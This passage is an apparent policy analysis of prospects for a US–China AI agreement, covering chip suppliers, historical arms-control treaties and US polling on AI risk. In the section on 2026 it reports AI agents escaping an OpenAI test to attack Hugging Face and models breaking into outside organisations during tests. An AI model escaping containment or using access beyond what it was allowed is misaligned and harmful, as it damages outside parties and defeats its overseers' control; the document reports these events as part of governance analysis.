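The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea have some power over the supply of chips, because they are home to companies that neither the American nor the Chinese AI industry can easily replace. Together they could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, processors or memory from a country that refused limits. They would find it very hard to threaten the United States, because all three rely on it for their security. Withholding supplies would also do little about the millions of chips already in use. The three governments could do more to enforce an agreement between the United States and China than to bring one about.

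Countries that host data centres matter too, because developers can rent chips there that they are not allowed to buy. The American rule of November 2026 covers overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. In July, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Those countries could demand a say in a regime that the United States and China would otherwise run. If the regime offered them too little, they could also host the training of models that it forbids.

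The companies have more immediate influence, because they own the models and employ the people who would have to stop. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. Their statements deserve some weight because the three are competitors and a slowdown would cost them money. But they did not persuade Trump, and Mint reports that senior figures in China's AI industry have generally not called for a slowdown on safety grounds. American companies that paused alone would also risk losing customers to companies that kept going.

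The companies have also argued against restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that Altman and Amodei have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI first, and that OpenAI has used competition with China to argue against specific regulations. Politicians who now repeat those arguments can quote the same people who are asking them to slow down.

Wang, who co-wrote the sabotage proposal, is now Meta's chief AI officer. On 22 November 2026 he wrote that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are, and that AI researchers would have to leave the "default path". Companies could support such warnings by offering their own data centres for trial inspections. The trials would not bind China, but they would give American negotiators a tested inspection method to propose.

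## What do earlier controls on dangerous technology show?

Governments have agreed to limit dangerous technologies before, sometimes with rivals they expected to cheat. It helps to compare those agreements by what they banned or required, how compliance was checked, who gained from joining, and what event preceded them.

| Agreement | What it banned or required | How parties checked | Who gained | What came first |
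|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 (never adopted) | Ban on national control of dangerous nuclear work | An international authority would run or inspect it | Mainly the United States, which would disarm last | Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| Hotline, 1963 | A direct line between Washington and Moscow | No checks needed | Both superpowers | Cuban missile crisis |
| Test ban, 1963 | Ban on nuclear tests except underground | Each side's own detectors | People exposed to fallout, and powers that had already tested | Fallout scares, then the Cuban crisis |
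| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Ban on new nuclear-armed states | International inspectors | Nuclear powers, and states that wanted reactors or unarmed neighbours | Spread of the bomb to five countries |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Ban on making or keeping biological weapons | No inspections | States without such weapons | American renunciation in 1969 |
| Accident conventions, 1986 | Warning and help after nuclear accidents | No inspections | Neighbours of nuclear plants, and the nuclear industry | Chernobyl |
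| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals | National reports and air measurements | Nearly everyone, including makers of substitutes | Discovery of the ozone hole |
| Missile treaty, 1987 | Ban on ground-launched missiles of medium range | Inspectors and satellites | Both superpowers, and Europe | Missile deployments and mass protests |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Ban on chemical weapons | International inspectors | States without such weapons, and chemical exporters | Gas attacks in the Iran–Iraq War |
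| Convention on Nuclear Safety, 1994 | Basic duties for operating nuclear plants | Reports that members review together | Neighbours of unsafe reactors | Chernobyl and the Soviet collapse |

### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and some of its officials wanted to hand them over to an international body. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how the idea became American policy and then failed.

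A panel led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer doubted that inspections alone could stop a country from building a bomb. It proposed a United Nations authority that would own all uranium mines and do all nuclear work with military uses. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no country would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch told the United Nations that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He made the terms harsher. No country could veto punishments, which might include atomic attack. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the Americans kept their bombs until a later stage. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that this asked the Soviet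 Union to show its only two cards before the United States decided whether to go on playing.

Five days later, the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order. The United States would destroy its bombs within three months, each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

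Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years, so they saw little reason to give it up. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, took most of them by surprise. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its security.

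After Hiroshima, the public and many officials were alarmed enough to take seriously proposals that would normally have sounded naive. But this alarm did not resolve the question of who would disarm first. It also led to a domestic fight over who should control atomic energy, and the scientists who had campaigned for international control spent much of 1946 on that instead. Supporters of an AI treaty could lose time in the same way if public fear leads to a long domestic battle over regulation.

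*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that a country will never see a plan as fair if it locks in a rival's lead. If a halt to AI development bound China and the United States on the same day, neither would have to stop first, but China could still object that it would be stopping in second place.

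### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969, amid protests over the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. The United States therefore gave up very little by signing, and it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

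The convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union broke it from the start. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* says that before the convention took effect in 1975, Soviet scientists had begun a programme to make weapons with recombinant DNA, then a new technique for combining genes. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an apparently civilian network founded in 1974 that employed 30,000 to 40,000 people. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed dozens of people, the government blamed contaminated meat.

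Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed since the Biological Weapons Convention began, according to *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases*.

That history gives reason to doubt that informants would expose a secret AI project. If the programme had faced a 5% chance of discovery each month, it would have had about one chance in 10,000 of lasting 15 years. A monthly chance of 0.4% would have given it roughly even odds. One programme cannot establish a rate, and the Soviet Union was unusually closed, but the programme had tens of thousands of potential informants, far more than a small AI project would have.

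The convention may even have made the programme harder to find. Davis (1999) argues in *Nuclear blindness* that Western governments became complacent after the American renunciation and the convention, closing intelligence desks and cutting budgets. An AI treaty without checks could create the same false confidence.

Later attempts to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention failed. In 2001 the United States withdrew its support for a draft protocol, partly because it thought the protocol would falsely suggest that an international body could verify compliance, according to *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat*. The same equipment can make vaccines and weapons, so inspectors may find nothing conclusive. American officials also worried that inspections would expose companies' secrets, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues,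 2024). AI inspectors would also have to distinguish harmful uses from harmless ones and protect companies' secrets.

States have rarely used biological weapons, but treaties may have had little to do with this. Grunden and Tuovinen (2025), in *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, point instead to deterrence, technical limits and the difficulty of using them. They call the 1925 protocol, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons, a qualified success at best.

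### Three treaties that mostly worked

The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five countries that then had nuclear weapons keep them, while the other members promised not to build any. In return, they received help with nuclear power, a promise of eventual disarmament, and some assurance that their neighbours would not get the bomb either. Nearly every country has joined, though India, Pakistan and Israel never did.

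Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. The treaty is therefore a better precedent for the United States and China keeping AGI from other countries than for the two countries giving it up themselves.

IAEA inspectors check the nuclear material that member countries declare. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), whose author later led the RAND paper on layered checks, found that the original system repeatedly missed secret sites because governments had designed it around declared ones. Iraq nearly built a bomb despite inspections. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed its programme, governments agreed to give inspectors much wider powers, though each country has to accept them separately.

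Baker knows of no major failure of the stronger system. That is encouraging, but few countries have tried to cheat under it, and successful cheating might never be discovered. Detecting a violation also doesn't always stop it. Inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in 1992, but the country left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

The IAEA cannot punish violations itself. It reports them to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions. The IAEA's own board represents a broader range of countries. According to Wasil and colleagues, 13 of its 35 seats are reserved for countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the rest are filled by elections that aim for regional balance. Governments that would not accept an AGI council run by China and the United States alone might accept one with a board more like the IAEA's.

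The Chemical Weapons Convention required more of the great powers, because it bans the weapons for everyone. Its inspectors visit private chemical plants, which makes it a useful precedent for inspecting AI companies. Members finished destroying their declared stockpiles in 2023. Chemical companies had reason to support the treaty, because it restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay outside it. But many armies had already concluded that gas had limited use against well-protected troops, so giving it up was easier than giving up AGI would be.

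A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote to stop it. That voting rule would fix the main weakness of challenge inspections in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, under which a single Council member could block one. But no government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013, and the other members suspended some of its rights only in 2021.

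The Montreal Protocol is the most successful of the three. It began with a plan to halve production of CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and members later agreed to phase them out almost completely. Every member of the United Nations has joined. Poorer countries got more time and, from 1990, money to pay for the change. Members could not trade the chemicals with countries outside the treaty. American manufacturers expected stricter rules at home, so they had a reason to want foreign competitors bound by the same limits. They also hoped to sell the substitutes.

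Scientists can detect violations of the Montreal Protocol by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery became public. A secret training run releases nothing that a foreign laboratory could measure. AGI also has no obvious substitute, since a government that hopes to dominate the world with it is unlikely to settle for the controllable tools that Aguirre proposes.

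The ozone negotiations began before the alarm over the Antarctic hole. Governments signed a framework convention in March 1985, two months before British researchers published their discovery of the hole. The discovery made the problem more urgent and helped turn a treaty with almost no obligations into one with real limits.

### When alarm came first

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test dropped fallout on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew later died. Fear of fallout spread, and by the end of the decade American parents were sending researchers their children's baby teeth to test for radioactive strontium. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States still did not sign the test ban until August 1963, nine years after the boat was hit, and after the collapse of a voluntary pause in testing in 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis.

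The treaty did not require inspectors, because each side could detect tests in the atmosphere, in space or under water from outside the other's territory. The negotiators left out underground tests after failing to agree on how many inspections to allow. Public alarm probably helped bring about the treaty, since fallout was the main reason testing had become a political issue. The treaty dealt with fallout but did not limit the arms race, and both superpowers carried out more tests after it than before.

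The Cuban crisis led more directly to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. Messages had taken hours to arrive during the crisis, and the two governments agreed on the line eight months later. People had suggested a hotline before, but it might have taken years longer without the crisis. The United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation, according to War on the Rocks, and it led to permanent centres for exchanging warnings in 1987. The hotline did not commit either side to limit its weapons, and the first treaties limiting their long-range nuclear forces came only in 1972. The American and Chinese channel for AI incidents would probably not produce limits quickly either.

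The nuclear freeze movement drew a much larger crowd than any protest about AI so far. In June 1982 about a million people gathered in New York to demand an end to the testing, production and deployment of new nuclear weapons. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate did not, and Ronald Reagan, who opposed a freeze, won 49 states in the 1984 election.

In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. It eliminated almost 2,700 ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and gave each side's inspectors access to the other's bases. Protest may well have helped by giving Reagan and his European allies a reason to show that they were willing to negotiate, but the talks made little progress until Gorbachev took power in 1985. Some historians also credit the missiles the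 United States deployed in Europe despite the protests, which gave the Soviet Union a reason to bargain. Alarm at most hastened the treaty, which was quite different from the freeze the protesters wanted.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had some of the strongest checks in arms control, and Baker knows of no major violation that they missed. But the United States withdrew in 2019 over a Russian missile, which it said broke the treaty's limits, and the treaty ended. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, also lost its inspections. Wasil and colleagues recount that Russia suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026. A dispute over Taiwan could similarly lead the United States or China to suspend an AI agreement that both were obeying.

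Chernobyl led to the fastest treaties on the list. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government took nearly three days to disclose it. Five months after the explosion, the IAEA's members adopted one convention on early warning and another on emergency help. Earlier preparation had a lot to do with their speed. The warning convention was based on guidelines that the IAEA had published in 1984 and the Soviet Union had helped draft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986).

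The negotiators also put off the harder questions. They rejected proposals to cover accidents with nuclear weapons and to require reports of smaller accidents. A country has to give warning only if radiation is likely to cross a border and affect another country's safety, and it can insist on keeping the details confidential. Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, called this "the common denominator that was achievable today".

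Governments did not adopt a treaty on reactor safety until 1994. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Western governments were worried about the reactors it had left in eastern Europe. Even that treaty sets general duties instead of detailed standards, and its preamble, as printed in *Nuclear Safety* (2019), leaves responsibility for safety with the country where the plant stands. Chernobyl hastened a warning system that experts had already outlined, but it did much less to bring reactors under international control, even though every government had just seen how much harm a reactor accident could do.

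### Is AI enough like nuclear technology?

The best argument for the nuclear analogy is that nuclear weapons and AI both depend on scarce physical inputs. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, much as a large training run needs advanced chips. Two countries also lead in AI, as two once did in nuclear weapons, so a deal between them would address much of the problem.

Baker argues that governments could make checking large training runs no harder than nuclear checks that have already worked. Inspectors would need to know where data centres are, for example, but the Americans and the Soviets told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker's rough calculations put the direct cost of inspections at or below what states accept for nuclear material. This all depends on preparation, including secure ways to inspect chips and an early inspection system. That system could start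 out incomplete and be expanded, as every one of the strongest nuclear systems grew out of a weaker one.

However, Baker was considering AI development in large data centres, and the analogy is much weaker for small hidden sites. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and has changed fairly little since 1945. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough. By contrast, some estimates suggest that the compute needed for a given AI ability falls by two-thirds each year. If the plutonium requirement had fallen that fast, inspectors would have been looking for 33 grams after five years.

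AI chips and models are also harder to track than nuclear material. Hatz cites work by Sastry and colleagues, who support controls on chips but accept that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that releasing a trained model has no direct nuclear equivalent. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so an inventory check would not reveal the theft as it would with plutonium.

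Another difference is that governments funded and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas private companies develop most AI and already sell it throughout the economy. Limits on AI would therefore cost businesses and consumers far more than limits on nuclear technology did in 1946. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) adds that international organisations such as the United Nations are often badly suited to direct participation by companies and often strongly oppose it. Inspections of chemical plants suggest that governments can overcome this difficulty, at least when the industry is willing.

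Zaidi and Dafoe identify a difference between nuclear weapons and AI that may matter more than any of these. Once a country can retaliate after any nuclear attack, more weapons add little to its security, so it can accept a limit. Nobody has found a similar threshold for AI. A government that thinks each better model will make it stronger has a reason to keep developing them, even if it already has enough AI to defend itself.

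Hatz defends the nuclear analogy by arguing that differences can be instructive too. Governments can learn from nuclear history which approaches will fail, and that radical proposals have been seriously considered before. This defence is sensible, but it does not make nuclear treaties evidence that an AI treaty would work. Scher and colleagues, whose draft borrows from many of these agreements, accept that precedent can show only that governments can carry out such a plan, not that it will be effective.

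### What the successful cases have in common

The treaties that worked best covered things that inspectors could count or outsiders could detect, such as missiles, chemicals or nuclear explosions. The Biological Weapons Convention had no system for verifying compliance, and the Soviet Union, a founding member, violated it for years. Compliance with a cap on very large AI training runs could be checked today, but compliance with a ban on research or small runs mostly could not.

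Successful treaties also gave countries a reason to join besides the danger itself. Members received reactors, money or trade that outsiders could not easily get. Access to AI chips could give most countries a similar reason to join. It would not sway the United States, whose companies design the chips, and it would matter less and less to China as it learns to make its own.

The leading powers usually gave up things they could manage without. They kept their nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued testing underground after the 1963 partial test ban. They could replace CFCs, and chemical weapons had lost much of their military appeal.

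Alarm led to agreements fastest when a draft was ready and the terms required little of governments. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and governments adopted the conventions on nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl. Agreements that restricted weapons or set rules for reactors took years and usually also needed a change in relations between the great powers.

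Ten cases are too few to show which of these features matters most. Four features, each present or absent, make 16 combinations, so most combinations have one case or none. The cases are also not independent, since the same two superpowers shaped most of them, and the hotline and the test ban followed the same crisis. The list is mostly signed treaties, so it leaves out many failed negotiations that few people remember.

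Only the Baruch Plan asked the leading powers to give up a technology they considered decisive, and it failed. It is the closest precedent for a ban on AGI, but it is a single case, and it involved Stalin and an American nuclear monopoly. Zaidi and Dafoe warn against relying on its outcome, because one large shock could have changed the decisions that led to it.

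## How does the public react when AI surprises it?

AI can surprise people with an ability they thought was years away, or with an accident or attack. The biggest jump in Americans' concern about AI in recent years followed a display of ability, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, even though an accident seems more likely to frighten people because the harm is visible.

### What happened in 2026

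In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped from a test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests, and it disclosed another case in September. Later that month, OpenAI reported that its agents had probed American government websites, and it paused training its latest models.

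AI also advanced quickly that year. The best AI score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve, rose from 0.5% in March to 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, but warned that some results could contain errors.

These events came close together, and in September insiders at the AI companies also warned publicly about the danger. A poll taken that autumn therefore cannot show which event or warning people were reacting to.

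### The jump after ChatGPT

Our World in Data, a research site, notes that long-running, comparable polls on AI are rare. One of the best is by Pew Research Center (2026), which has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. YouGov (2023) asked about a more extreme outcome in April 2023 and found that 46% of 20,810 American adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. YouGov (2023) repeated the question in November, and MarketingProfs, a marketing publication, reported the result from late 2024.

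| Date | More concerned than excited (Pew) | Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | |
| December 2022 | 38% | |
| April 2023 | | 46% |
| August 2023 | 52% | |
| November 2023 | | 43% |
| August 2024 | 51% | |
| Late 2024 | | 36% |
| June 2025 | 50% | |
| June 2026 | 52% | |

Pew's December 2022 poll began 12 days after the launch of ChatGPT and found almost no change from the year before. The 14-point jump came over the next eight months, as millions of people tried the system, OpenAI released a much better model, and hundreds of scientists and executives signed the statement on extinction. Seeing what AI could do probably mattered, but people may have learned from the warnings to see it as a threat. In Britain, YouGov (2023) found a ten-point rise in the share of people who named AI as a top threat to human survival, after six years of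 asking.

Experiments can isolate the effect of the news better than polls can. In three experiments published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines to 10,800 people. Some headlines described AI as a possible catastrophe, while others described its immediate harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate harms. People worried more about immediate harms throughout. News of danger can therefore cause some worry, but the worry may not last, and outside an experiment people see such headlines among the rest of the day's news.

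### Did the accidents raise concern?

Before the attack on Hugging Face, most Americans already wanted AI to slow down or face regulation. In February 2026, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). In May, 77% of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, according to Fox News's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026).

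Polls after the attack mostly found about as much concern as before. Reuters/Ipsos reported in October that 62% of voters thought AI could get out of control and endanger humanity, about the same as in August 2025. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 53% of Americans in September expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. The Quinnipiac question is a weak test of alarm, because someone could be alarmed by the attack without expecting it to affect their daily life.

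Another Reuters/Ipsos question did show an increase. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the question was first asked in March, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. But the September poll had 1,277 respondents, and a difference of up to four points between two polls of about that size could easily be due to chance. The August poll also came after the attack, so a real increase would reflect the events and warnings of September more than the attack itself.

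The share of people who think AI is moving too fast has not clearly risen either. YouGov (2026) found 71% in May, and a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found 64% in October, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. The pollsters worded their questions differently, so the lower figure does not show that concern fell, but it does make a large rise over the summer unlikely.

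Anger may have grown more than worry. In a repeated survey, the share of Americans who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026). Anger could matter politically even if the number of worried people stays the same. But the two figures are nearly two years apart, so much of the increase may have come before the attack.

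The reaction was probably weak partly because the attack confirmed what people already believed. Most people had also probably never heard of the company it hit, and they could not see the damage for themselves, whereas anyone could try ChatGPT. The events of 2026 are evidence of how the public reacts to accidents that alarm experts but don't disrupt ordinary life. An accident that cut off electricity or killed people might have a very different effect.

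### How many people fear extinction?

Four polls in September and October 2026 asked Americans about AI as a threat to humanity. The results ranged from 17% to 73%, depending on the question and which answers one counts.

| Poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Very concerned about the same | 38% |
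| Politico/Public First, September | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Politico/Public First, September | A significant risk or near certainty | 37% |
| Politico/Public First, September | Near certainty | 17% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | AI could get out of control and endanger humanity | 62% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October | High risk of human extinction | 33% |

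The Politico results come from The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), which reported on a survey of 2,064 adults. The ABC results come from The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

Much of the spread comes from the word "concerned". Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can reasonably be concerned, because the outcome would be so bad, but would not call the risk high. Quinnipiac also asked whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival, which is easy to agree with. Campaigners can quote the 73% figure and sceptics the 33% figure, but both may reflect much the same opinions.

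The stronger answers are closer together. About 38% were very concerned, 37% saw a significant risk or near certainty, and 33% saw a high risk. Roughly a third of Americans therefore seem to take the danger very seriously, though it is hard to know how firmly they hold this view. If 17% of adults really believed that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, far more of them would probably be protesting.

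A survey result can also look different when compared with answers to the survey's other questions. In April 2023, YouGov asked about several possible causes of human extinction, and at least four of them worried more people than AI did. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs, about twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction.

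Americans also worry more about people using AI than about AI acting alone. Even after the summer's incidents, 52% told Quinnipiac they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous agents. A law against misuse would address the more common fear, but it might do little to stop a company from building AGI.

### Slow down or stop?

Support for a halt depends heavily on the alternatives pollsters offer. When Quinnipiac gave respondents four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% said the companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% said they should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, although most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

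More people choose a pause when the question has no middle option. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, 31% wanted it to continue, and the rest did not know. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns for limits on AI, found that just under two-thirds favoured an immediate pause until developers prove that AI is safe. Nearly three-quarters in the same poll supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many people apparently supported both. Respondents may not distinguish a pause from a slowdown as carefully as treaty drafters do.

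Most Americans already wanted slower AI development before the 2026 incidents. In May 2025, 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, according to Axios' *Americans to business* (2025). In September 2026, 55% told Reuters/Ipsos that slowing down would be a good thing and 13% that it would be bad. Respondents to the first poll had to choose between slow and fast development, while those in the second could say they were unsure, which probably explains why the second figure is lower.

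Rules that stop short of a halt are much more popular. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. This helps the case for licensing or shared safety tests more than the case for the halt that Scher and colleagues want. The downside pollsters usually mention is slower AI progress, which is little sacrifice for people who already think AI is moving too fast. Support might fall if people heard about lost investments or foreign inspectors.

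Some poll results favour international action. Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's poll ranked international scientific organisations among the top bodies that should decide how advanced AI develops, and technology companies fourth. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought it more important for the United States to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% thought the opposite. These polls offer little support for the claim by some American politicians that voters would never forgive them for slowing down in a race with China. But people might answer differently if China had just announced a breakthrough.

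### Concern without salience

Worried people may still vote on other issues. AI's salience, the weight people give it compared with other issues, has been much lower than their level of concern would suggest.

Before the midterm elections of November 2026, 44% of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote, which placed it 11th out of 16 issues, according to Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). The economy came first, at 84%, and healthcare and immigration were also well ahead of AI. AI ranked slightly above the environment and the size of government, which American parties have fought over for decades.

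That question makes an issue look more important than it is, because voters can call any number of issues very important. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series is a stricter test, in which Americans name the country's most important problem without being given a list. AI had no category of its own between April and October 2026, and the nearest one, the advancement of computers and technology, stood at 1% in August, September and October. Some people who feared losing their jobs to AI may have been counted under the economy, but the attack on Hugging Face did not make AI a leading national worry.

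By comparison, 46% of Americans named terrorism as the top problem in the month after the 11 September 2001 attacks, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026). By August 2026 the figure was below 1%. A terrible enough event can therefore raise public concern about an issue very quickly, but supporters of lasting regulation could not count on that concern staying high.

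In September, 69% told Reuters/Ipsos that they had followed reports of AI companies calling for a slowdown, so missing the news does not fully explain the issue's low salience. Most people favoured slowing down, but other things mattered more to them.

Senior congressional staff had a similar impression in April, when only 6% expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues, compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). Legislators they advise might agree with voters about AI but still prioritise the cost of living.

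Data centres may be the exception. In Pew's election survey, 61% of voters disliked political leaders who supported building data centres nearby, and 8% liked such leaders. A data centre is a noisy building in a particular district, so its neighbours know whom to blame. Opposition to new sites could slow American AI companies somewhat, but it would not limit what they train in their existing data centres.

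### Are the parties moving apart?

A treaty would need Senate votes from both parties, so concern in one party would help much less than concern in both. In a YouGov poll from around the start of June 2026, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's October poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but about half of Republicans said it was developing too fast.

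Between those polls, Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, and some Republicans may have followed him. But different organisations ran the two polls, and two results are not enough to establish a trend. Pew's election survey also found a gap, with 54% of Democratic voters and 34% of Republican voters calling AI very important to their vote.

Party loyalty affects some answers. Pew found that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% in 2024, under a Democratic president, to 74% in February 2026, under a Republican one. Among Republicans, the share fell from 70% to 61%.

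The parties still agree on a good deal. In the Politico poll, 17% on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and 44% of those on the right favoured a pause, compared with 58% on the left. Most Republicans and most Democrats in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority. About four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI. A candidate from either party could therefore still take up the issue, though that may get harder the longer the issue is associated with opposition to one president.

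### Do people get used to it?

Habituation means that people react less to something the more often they encounter it. If it applies to AI, each new advance will cause less alarm than the one before, and waiting for a bigger surprise would be a poor strategy.

In YouGov's polls, the fear of extinction fell by ten points between April 2023 and late 2024, even though AI improved a great deal in those months. The drop was too large to be chance. But YouGov (2025) found the fear rising again after March 2025. In early 2026, 41% told YouGov they were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, but this question was broader and cannot be compared directly with the earlier ones.

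General unease has lasted longer. Pew's figure has stayed between 50% and 52% since 2023, while the share of people who are more excited than concerned has fallen from 15% in late 2022 to 9%. About half of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024, although Pew changed the question slightly. Concern did not fall as use grew, which suggests that familiarity does not make people comfortable with AI. Rutgers found that worry was also common among people who use AI every day.

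Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that opinion moved in opposite directions in different age groups while the overall average held steady. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI worsened in 2026 after two years of improvement, and that young adults had become especially sceptical.

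Worry about jobs is a likely reason. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% to 73%, and the share of all adults who expect this rose from 64% to 71%. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% of workers worried that technology would make their own jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier.

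Americans therefore seem to have become used to impressive demonstrations without becoming comfortable with AI. Their concern has recently grown most clearly where AI might affect their own lives. This could produce steady pressure for laws to protect workers, but it gives politicians less reason to pursue a treaty on AGI.

### Opinion outside the United States

Americans are unusually worried about AI. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, half of respondents in the United States and in Italy were more concerned than excited, compared with a median of 34% across all countries and 16% in South Korea.

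China was not one of the 25, but other polling suggests that its public is much more positive about AI. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index cited an Ipsos survey in which 83% of Chinese respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products and services, compared with 39% of Americans. Online surveys in China tend to reach people who are more urban and educated than average, and some respondents may hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. These biases probably don't account for the whole 44-point gap.

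Judging by both surveys, an event that alarmed American voters might worry the Chinese public much less. American negotiators could then be under pressure to reach an agreement quickly, while Chinese negotiators could wait for better terms. However, both surveys predate the incidents of 2026, and Chinese opinion could change after an accident at home.

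## How does public alarm become law, and when does it fail to?

A majority of voters can want a law for years without getting it, so widespread worry about AI may not lead to regulation. Political scientists have four well-known accounts of how alarm affects lawmaking. In all four, a shock can make politicians pay attention, but the accounts differ on what has to happen next and on whether the resulting laws are any good.

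### The policy window

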